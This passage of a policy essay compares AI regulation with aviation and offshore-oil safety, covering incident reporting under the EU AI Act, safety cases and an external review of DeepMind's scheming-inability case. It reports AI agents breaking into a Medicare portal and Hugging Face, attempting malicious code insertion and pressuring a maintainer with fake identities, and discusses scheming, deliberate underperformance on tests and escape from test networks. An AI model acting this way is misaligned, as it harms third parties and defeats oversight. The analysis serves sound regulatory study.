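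In a formal risk analysis in December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft (Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019)). The agency also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within ten seconds (AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019)), and it let the aircraft keep flying.

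Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft after estimating fifteen crashes, and said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer. The estimate covered the whole life of a fleet that Boeing had mostly not built yet. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 45 years, they would accumulate 216,000 aircraft-years, or about one crash per 14,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were flying in early 2019, and they flew less than 150 aircraft-years in the four and a half months between the two crashes. At the FAA's rate, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%. Allowing for aircraft that join the fleet late or retire early might double it. On those numbers, waiting a few months for new software looked fairly safe.

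The numbers depended heavily on the assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would cope. If the accident rate is proportional to the share of crews that fail, and half fail instead of one in a hundred, the 1% becomes 50%. The FAA had little evidence on how ordinary crews would cope with several alarms at once, and the crew whose performance prompted the analysis had not coped.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, and all 157 people on board died. The crew had cut the power to the stabiliser, as the directive instructed, but could not move it by hand at that speed. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

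China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. According to the FAA's statement in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, the agency completed a second risk analysis that day, and investigators worked overnight on satellite data that might link the two crashes. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

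According to JURIST, the House committee blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment, among other causes. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates safety findings on critical design features to a manufacturer, it must also check the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

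These reforms mostly improve the first approval. An expert panel of the National Academies made 13 recommendations for improving the risk analysis method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel. The agency still uses its own judgement to decide whether to ground an aircraft.

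### Restricting by default

In 2018, the FAA had all four parts of an incident-triggered review: a crash that nobody could hide, immediate notice, staff who re-examined the risk, and the power to ground the 737 MAX. But the aircraft's permission to fly stayed in force unless the FAA decided to change it. Anyone who wanted to ground the MAX had to argue against an estimate that made the risk of a few more months of flying look small.

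A trigger is still useful without a default restriction. Within nine days of the Lion Air crash, pilots had a warning and Boeing was working on a repair. But the trigger fails when the review repeats the mistake in the original approval, as this review did by again relying on pilots to react quickly.

The law could restrict a product by default when an incident contradicts an assumption behind its approval. A broader rule that grounded an aircraft type after every crash would be absurd, since most crashes have little to do with the design. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that crews would recognise and counter the misfire. The Lion Air crew did not, so the narrower rule would have kept the MAX on the ground until the FAA had better evidence, for instance from simulator trials with ordinary airline crews. Regulators could apply the rule only if the approval listed its assumptions.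 The rule would also ground some safe aircraft, because one crew's failure might reflect poor training or bad luck.

Defaults like this should cost less for AI. An airline earns nothing from a grounded aircraft, but an AI company can often remove one tool from a model, or return to the previous version, and keep selling the rest of the service. The restriction can match the assumption that failed. For example, if a model got out of a test network that was supposed to contain it, the company could run it without internet access until somebody had explained how it got out.

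### Article 73 of the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The definition, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

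The time limits in the European Commission's *Article 73* run from the moment the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

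Providers must report sooner if they establish a causal link sooner, and they may send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

Article 73 requires the authority to take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. Under general EU product law, these can include withdrawing or recalling a product that presents a serious risk. Most reporting laws do not provide both a power to restrict a product and a deadline for using it. But the authority will often have to decide before the provider has finished investigating, and it could meet the "appropriate measures" requirement by doing very little.

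The third part is the weakest, because the provider investigates its own system and Article 73 does not require anyone to reopen the conformity assessment or compare the incident with the conditions of the original test. The provider has to cooperate with a notified body "where relevant", but most listed uses don't involve one. If an exam-marking system unfairly failed a group of pupils, for example, its provider could report the incident on time, correct the fault and keep relying on its old declaration of conformity. The system would need a new assessment only if the correction counted as a substantial modification.

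Some sectors have narrower reporting duties because other laws already require them to report. Under Article 73, makers of medical devices need to report only infringements of fundamental rights, and Latham & Watkins gives critical infrastructure as another example. This saves companies from reporting everything twice, but AI regulators may not hear directly about a fault in one diagnostic program that also exists in a similar one.

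Article 73, like the monitoring duty in Article 72, will have little to apply to until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. It was not applied to any of the incidents that drew attention in 2026.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after failing to get non-public data from a government body. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on documents later tabled in parliament, which describe an internal agent without the safeguards usual in public models. The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

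| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach by searching back through billions of agent runs. It then emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI apologised and accepted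 that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

A reporting deadline would have helped less than the criticism suggests. If Article 73's 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. But the deadline runs from awareness, so it would not have shortened the 54 days in which nobody had noticed the breach. The breach might not have met Article 73's definition anyway, since it caused no death, no lasting disruption and no known exposure of personal data. A duty to search recent runs for break-ins, say every week, would have saved more time than a shorter deadline. The government also needed somebody to receive the report, since the emailed report took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

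The documents show that officials confirmed and repaired the flaw in the portal. But no Australian regulator was responsible for determining whether OpenAI's tests had given any warning that the agent would break into a government system. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Replaying an incident

AISI's own accident in July 2026 was a more useful model of re-examination. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. According to the institute's figures, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. They included attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source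 project and to pressure its maintainer with fake identities (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

Researchers later replayed the scenario in simulation on several models. In a replay, the evaluator rebuilds the situation in which a model misbehaved and changes one condition at a time. This can show whether the behaviour was a fluke and whether other models share it, and it can test any explanations offered to excuse it.

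AISI reported in October that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. This is evidence against the obvious excuse, that the model attacked because it believed its targets were part of the simulation. It also rules out the simplest fix, telling the model more clearly what was real.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay but also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from suspecting a test rather than from better behaviour, and a simulated replay cannot easily separate the two. A replay also covers only the kind of incident that has already happened.

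Still, unlike the FAA's December 2018 analysis, the replay tested the assumption that would have excused the incident. The arrangement fell short of aviation's standards in two ways, because AISI was investigating an accident in its own laboratory and has no power to restrict a model whatever it finds. Anthropic said it would also assess the transcripts, but it made the model. OpenAI let an outside organisation, METR, investigate one of its incidents, though no law required it to.

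### The AI Act's research exemption

That incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July the company disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI revealed that the agent had come from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The incident involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

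Article 55 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 sets no deadline in days. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that it filed no formal report on a May incident involving RubyGems, a repository of shared code.

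Lawyers disagree about whether such incidents are serious enough to count. Fischer and Presta say the Hugging Face attack arguably falls outside the definition because it caused none of the listed harms, and that the Commission guidance that includes cybersecurity breaches is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

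A larger dispute is whether the Act covers testing at all. Article 2(8), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before their release. Taken literally, that would put most of the 2026 incidents outside the AI Office's powers. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market. He says applying the Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

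The first of three main replies relies on the Commission's statement to Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's "entire lifecycle", from the start of its large pre-training run. The AI Office would then be examining the company's risk management, and the escape would be evidence that this had failed. This reply seems the most promising of the three, because a duty to manage risk during training would mean little if testing never counted.

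The second reply is that the exclusion applies only before release, so it does not obviously protect a company that tests a model already on sale. Some lawyers extend this argument to models that a company's own staff use for real work, since that use may count as putting them into service. The argument depends on the facts of each incident, and it does not apply to a model that has never left the laboratory.

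The third relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks a real company has certainly encountered real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and these companies intended their tests to stay inside a laboratory. The text can be read to cover a careful field trial but not an accidental break-in, though that would be an odd result.

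Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate frontier models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

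Even a successful investigation might change little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and switched to another. Restricting the old model would then have no effect unless the Commission also required evidence that the new one did not share the fault. A replay on the new model could provide some of that evidence.

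### Incidents that nobody reports

A review cannot begin if nobody reports the incident, and a strong trigger gives companies a reason not to report. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Medical devices have had reporting rules for much longer, yet about half of the recalled AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied had no matching report.

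Suppose that reporting an incident leads to a restriction that costs the company R. If the company hides it, the incident comes out anyway with probability d, and the company then bears the restriction plus a penalty P. A company that cares only about money will report if d(R + P) > R, that is, if

P > R(1 − d)/d.

If half of all hidden incidents come out, the penalty for hiding one must be larger than the cost of the restriction. If one in ten comes out, the penalty must be more than nine times that cost. A severe default restriction may therefore need a penalty that no court would impose. Legislators could lower the cost by making the first restriction short and narrow, or help more hidden incidents come out by giving victims, staff and outside testers a way to report them. Hugging Face, for example, had disclosed its break-in before OpenAI explained it.

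Voluntary disclosure weakens this objection a little. OpenAI and Anthropic both published incidents that outsiders might never have found, and Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts to look for more. But they disclosed these incidents while public attention was high and no law made disclosure harmful to their business. Companies may disclose less once reporting an incident can lead to a product being taken off the market.

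Laws that define incidents by harm leave out near misses. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew stop it, and they landed safely. Their notes for the mechanics were incomplete, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. That earlier flight would not have been a serious incident under a definition like the AI Act's. AISI's July accident wouldn't have been one either, because the attacks failed.

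Aviation collects reports of near misses partly by making it safe to file them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. An AI law could similarly set a lower threshold for reporting an incident than for restricting a product, so that a failed attack would be recorded without halting the product's use.

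The number of reports would be hard to manage. If one agent run in ten million were a near miss, every billion runs would produce a hundred reports. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Companies would have to group similar cases, and the authority would probably read only a sample.

### When the first incident is too late

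A review triggered by an incident can only prevent similar incidents later. A default restriction after the Lion Air crash might have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, but not the 189 who had already died. Preventing repeats is still very valuable where harms are moderate and tend to recur, as with a faulty hiring tool. But it does little good if the danger is that a model helps someone start a pandemic, because the first event could cause most of the loss.

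For dangers of that kind, the trigger has to come before the harm, and it can be a test result. The law could require a report when an evaluator finds that a model has crossed an agreed threshold, as AISI arguably did in its November cyber tests, or when an agent escapes a test network without hurting anyone. The authority would then re-examine any approvals that had assumed the model could not do this. Such events mostly happen in laboratories, often before release, where the broadest reading of the research exemption would prevent the AI Office from looking.

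## Safety cases in place of checklists

After a warning of that kind, an authority can identify the affected approvals only if each approval came with a record of the assumptions behind it. A checklist doesn't record those assumptions. Suppose a developer ticks a box to confirm that it tested whether its model can help with biological weapons. The tick remains correct even if somebody later discovers that the test was far too easy.

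A safety case has to explain what the test supports. It has four main parts, which correspond roughly to those that Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe:

- a claim about outcomes, for example that a model poses no unacceptable risk of mass casualties when the public uses it through the company's website
- an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why they add up to it
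- evidence for the smaller claims, such as test results and expert judgements
- stated assumptions, which set the conditions under which the argument holds.

The reviewer should treat the system as unsafe unless the argument is convincing. In *NYTimes* (Leveson, 2014), an email discussion among safety engineers about a newspaper article, Tracy White complains that people used to checklists tend to argue that a system is safe because they did x, y and z, without explaining why those steps are enough for that particular system.

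### Piper Alpha

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), but the Piper Alpha disaster made them widely known. Explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform on 6 July 1988. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) gives the death toll as 167.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, concluded in 1990 that complying with detailed regulations had not been enough to ensure safety. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) gives the example of the water supply, which could have stopped the first fire early. An inspector could truthfully have recorded on a checklist that the platform had fire pumps, but the crew had put them on manual control to protect divers, and nobody managed to start them.

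Britain tried two other approaches to offshore safety before it required safety cases. At first, the authority responsible for safety was also supposed to promote oil production. A short period of detailed rules followed, which Steinzor, citing the legal scholar John Paterson, describes as unsuccessful. After the Cullen report, operators had to write a safety case for each installation and get the regulator to accept it.

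Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety case system at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes how it works in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The case must cover certain topics, but the operator chooses its own arguments and the regulator challenges them. Britain also kept some detailed rules, as Cullen wanted. Operators must thoroughly review their cases at intervals, so that a permission does not depend for decades on an argument nobody has reread.

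### Whether platforms became safer

In 2010 a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Hopkins reports in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that the presidential commission that investigated the blowout recommended an approach similar to the North Sea's. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who advised the commission, studied the idea and opposed it.

Wilkinson quotes Leveson's claim, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". He replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support the claim. His own evidence, a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, is better but still modest. The review found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, partly because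 some had never examined their operations so systematically before. It found mixed views on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review was about perceived benefits, and people who have spent years writing safety cases may be inclined to think them worthwhile.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. Their judgment deserves some weight because they work at the University of York, where much of the theory behind safety cases originated. The most substantial study they found relied on published literature and interviews.

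Better evidence would be hard to get. If disasters like Piper Alpha happened once every 25 years on average, there would be a 37% chance of going 25 years without one even if the new rules had changed nothing. That chance would fall below 5% only after 75 years, and by then much else about the industry would have changed. Ordinary injuries are more common, but Wilkinson notes that they correlate poorly with the risk of a major accident.

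Writing a safety case probably helps companies find hazards they had missed, but nobody has shown that it saves more lives than good detailed rules. Leveson points out that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on such rules, as does the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Wilkinson answers that the Navy's submarines are much alike and come in only a few classes, while almost every oil platform is different.

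Frontier models resemble oil platforms in that a few companies build them and the designs change quickly. Buhl and colleagues also argue that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would make frontier models safe. Hiring tools are more like the submarines, since there are many of them and they do much the same job. Detailed rules may work better for hiring tools, provided the rules specify the right tests.

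### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and claims that the chatbot cannot give serious help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. The evidence is that the chatbot did badly on proxy tasks, such as questions about laboratory methods, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous work.

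The result supports the claim only with the help of four premises:

1. Testing effort: the evaluators got at least as much out of the model as an attacker could.
2. Proxy tasks: a model that cannot do these tasks cannot give serious help with the real work.
3. Threat coverage: the evaluators considered every route by which an attacker might use the model.
4. Deployment setting: throughout the period of approval, the released model has no abilities or tools that the tested one lacked.

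Each premise supports one further step:

| Premise | What the company can conclude once it is added |
|---|---|
| None yet | The model failed these tasks in this test |
| Testing effort | The model cannot do these tasks, even for a determined attacker |
| Proxy tasks | It cannot give serious help by the routes the evaluators considered |
| Threat coverage | It cannot give serious help by any route |
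| Deployment setting | The released product cannot give serious help during the approval |

The premise about proxy tasks could turn out to be false. For example, all the tasks might be written questions, and a later study might find that novices benefit most from showing a model photographs of failed experiments and asking what went wrong. A model that did badly on the questions could still be good at this. The last three conclusions would then lose their support, although they might still be true. The second would stand, because the evaluators did find out what the model could do on those questions. The authority could see from the safety case that the company needs new tasks, whereas the study would change nothing on a checklist.

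If someone steals the model's weights and trains them further, only the last conclusion no longer holds. The test of the original model is still sound, but it doesn't describe every version in circulation.

The company can strengthen the argument by showing a margin of safety. If the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks, a slightly better prompt is unlikely to make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues also propose that evaluators fine-tune the model on the tasks, because a model that still fails after direct training probably lacks the ability.

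The premise about deployment depends partly on the customer. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that providers supply evidence of a system's abilities and known limits, while the organisations using it justify applying that evidence to their own setting and decisions. A hospital that gives its patients a customer-service chatbot would then have to argue that the provider's evidence applies to that use.

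An inability argument fails once the model has the ability in question. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest practice network in every run, so OpenAI could not support a claim that the model is unable to attack a hardened network, even with better premises. OpenAI would have to argue instead that its safeguards stop people from using the ability, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, or that the model reliably behaves well even when it could do harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the methods for supporting such arguments were much less established, so safety cases are easiest to write for less capable models, which need them least.

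### Making companies declare their assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that any law based on AI evaluations should require developers to publish a list of assumptions like these and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. Developers would have to stop development if the tests revealed unacceptable danger, or if they failed to list the assumptions or justify them adequately. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

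The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers could perhaps meet this standard for misuse by people. Evaluators can have advantages over ordinary users, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, and can consult experts who know what an attacker would try. The researchers see no current way to meet the standard for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. Such a model might find ways to cause harm that no human has considered, or deliberately do badly on the tests.

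Barnett and Thiergart are also doubtful about forecasts. A company may plan to keep training as long as its models show no early warning signs of a dangerous ability. This assumes that the signs appear before the ability does, and early enough for the next round of tests to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently predict how long the gap between the signs and the ability will be, or whether there will be one.

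Applied literally, the proposal would stop much of today's frontier development, because by its own account developers cannot justify several of the assumptions. Its defenders might reply that the evidence requires this. But an authority would be under great pressure to accept weak justifications instead, and the list of assumptions could become another form to complete. A milder rule would permit only what the justified assumptions support. If a company can justify its assumptions for a chatbot but not for an agent with internet access, it could release the chatbot without that access. The duty to publish the list seems worthwhile under either version, since it takes little effort and shows outsiders which assumptions to challenge.

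Clymer and colleagues propose that each approval cover a fixed "deployment window" and that any extension require a new assessment. Auditors would keep checking whether the safety argument still held, and the authority would revoke the approval at once if new evidence invalidated that argument.

Buhl and colleagues write the limits into the safety case. Their sample case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and surrounding software, plus further training with about a tenth of the original computing power. Once either allowance runs out, the developer must write a new case. This seems better than a period set in legislation, such as the AI Act's four years, because the developer has to justify the limit. It also settles in advance how much further training counts as a substantial modification. However, the developer benefits from generous allowances, so a regulator would need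 to challenge them like any other premise.

### Indicators that reopen the argument

Companies have often written a safety case to get a system approved and then filed it away. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) point out that safety cases typically certify a system at the design stage, although systems change once they are in operation. Their slides also describe a traditional attitude that if the argument has to change after release, it must have been invalid from the start. This attitude discourages companies from updating a safety case, even when its argument is bad.

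A dynamic safety case is one that people expect to revise. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* developed the idea with an example from aviation. The developer connects parts of the argument to measurable indicators, and a reading outside the expected range reopens that part. In the biological weapons example, each premise could have its own indicator:

| Premise | Possible indicator |
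|---|---|
| Testing effort | The best score that outside researchers get from the model on the original tasks |
| Proxy tasks | New studies of how much the model helps novices |
| Threat coverage | Real attempts at misuse by a route that is not on the list |
| Deployment setting | New tools, stolen weights or further training |

The first indicator would show when a test result has become outdated even though the model has not changed. If the best score was 20% at approval and a new prompting method raises it to 45%, an attacker could now get more out of the model than the evaluators did.

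A reading like this doesn't show how dangerous the model has become, so someone still has to redo the reasoning about its safety. *CUBICS* (2026), on safety-relevant machine-learning components, notes that monitoring during operation typically shows only whether a system has violated a limit and doesn't give a new estimate of how likely it is to fail.

Reopening the argument also has no legal effect by itself. The company could spend a year reconsidering a premise while still selling the product. To make the approval conditional, the law would have to restrict the product or let the approval lapse if the company missed a deadline for repairing the argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends reassessing a system at regular intervals, after major changes and when signs of unanticipated risks appear. A safety case could shorten these reviews by showing which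 conclusions a change or new risk affects.

### Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board, although a safety case for the aircraft had been completed the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, found that the Nimrod had carried this fire risk for decades. In a speech on the lessons, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) says that the Ministry of Defence outsourced the safety case to the original manufacturers, who declared the aircraft safe in a large amount of paperwork but missed obvious risks. People had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown safely for 30 years, despite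 its history of fuel leaks.

Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety". The faults he lists include excessive length, obscure language and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. He recommended that organisations write shorter documents themselves and call them "Risk Cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong.

The Nimrod safety case is strong evidence that a safety case can be worse than useless, because it reassured people who might otherwise have checked for themselves. It is weaker evidence against safety cases in general, since a checklist completed by the same contractor might have missed the same pipe. Wilkinson calls the Nimrod safety case seriously flawed and complains that critics rely on it too heavily.

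Feakins and colleagues, who favour safety cases, worry that frontier AI companies could repeat the mistake. They write that much of the AI literature treats a safety case as something a developer writes after building a model, to show that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests are only part of the argument for their safety. On this view, an AI safety case should begin before training and influence choices such as which data to leave out. Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting during development. But AI developers know much less than engine makers about how a design decision affects behaviour, so their safety cases will probably have to rely more on tests.

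### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

Leveson's first objection concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A company that sets out to argue that its product is safe will find reasons to think so. She believes reviewers have the same bias, and says most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect.

Wilkinson accepts that the bias is real and says this is why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. Another participant in the *NYTimes* discussion adds that the bias affects every kind of regulation. That is probably true, but safety cases are more vulnerable to it because the company chooses both the argument and the evidence.

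*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) shows what independent challenge can achieve for AI. It examines a public safety case in which Google DeepMind claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could do this only if it had both basic awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

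The reviewers found the claim vague. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a threshold, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers then disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing two failures in which nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold, which weakens the examples as evidence. CrowdStrike does show that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through, and DeepMind had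 supported its assumption that such oversight works with little more than an analogy to human employees.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. Inferring the second claim from the first requires the premises about proxy tasks and testing effort.

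Barrett and colleagues also asked how long the case would stay valid. Developers want a model to understand its own situation because that makes it more useful, so DeepMind would be trying to create an ability whose absence it cited as evidence of safety. The reviewers recommend that the case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research, so the gaps are not evidence that the company released a model on a bad argument. The review shows that outsiders can find serious problems in about four person-months, with little help from the developer. They could do so because DeepMind had published its reasoning, which gave them much more to criticize than a list of completed tests would have.

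Stating counter-evidence explicitly also helps guard against confirmation bias. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would invalidate a step in the argument, and a good safety case lists its defeaters and responds to each. DeepMind listed some, but the reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

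Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts routinely write a "risk case" against the system, which the regulator would read alongside the company's safety case. They recommend public funding so that the critics can put in as much effort as the company. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Their point about the history is fair, but it doesn't show that an opposing document would fail for AI.

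Estimates of confidence look less promising. In principle, the company could assign a probability to each premise and combine them. If each of the four premises in the biological weapons example has a 90% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. This is a useful warning that an argument can be shaky even when each step is fairly solid. But the 90% figures are guesses. Two of the reviewers tried a formal method for weighing DeepMind's evidence and found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". The review gives no numbers in its main text because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

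### Whether a regulator can say no

A regulator can challenge a safety case effectively only if it understands the argument well enough to reject it, and Leveson doubts that regulators do. She describes a European regulator who told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted the companies' risk calculations. When she asked how regulators could know whether those calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

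Staffing is part of the problem. By Leveson's figures from 2014, Norway had about 100 highly qualified people checking 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector per rig. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She expected a safety case system there to end up as hardly any oversight.

Reviewing safety cases is more feasible for frontier AI, since only a handful of companies build the models. The closest equivalents to safety cases in current AI law are the model reports that developers prepare under the EU's Code of Practice. If each review took four person-months, the Commission's 36 evaluation staff could complete 108 single-round reviews a year if they did nothing else. That is probably enough for the most important models, but not for the many hiring and credit-scoring systems that the AI Act calls high-risk.

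Finding people with the right knowledge is harder. Leveson doubts that many experts would work for a government salary, and AI companies can pay far more than the employers that usually compete with oil regulators for staff. Wilkinson replies that Britain and Australia gave their offshore regulators higher pay and status than the United States did. The example of AISI suggests that a government can also build some expertise in AI, although AISI has no power to reject anything.

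A regulator can reject a bad safety case without understanding all of it. Barrett and colleagues write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected DeepMind's case early for its missing definitions and system description, and asked for a better one. For a regulator to do this, the law must put the burden of proof on the company, so that an unclear argument counts as a failed one. Such a law would stop incomplete cases, but a complete case with a subtle error might still get through.

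Speed may be the harder problem. Three months is a long time when a company may replace its model within the year, and a real review would probably need several rounds. Buhl and colleagues suggest using fixed rules for risks that experts understand well and keeping safety cases for the newest systems. Over time, regulators could turn successful arguments into rules for later models of similar ability. This would reserve the scarce reviewers for untested arguments.

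### Driverless vehicles

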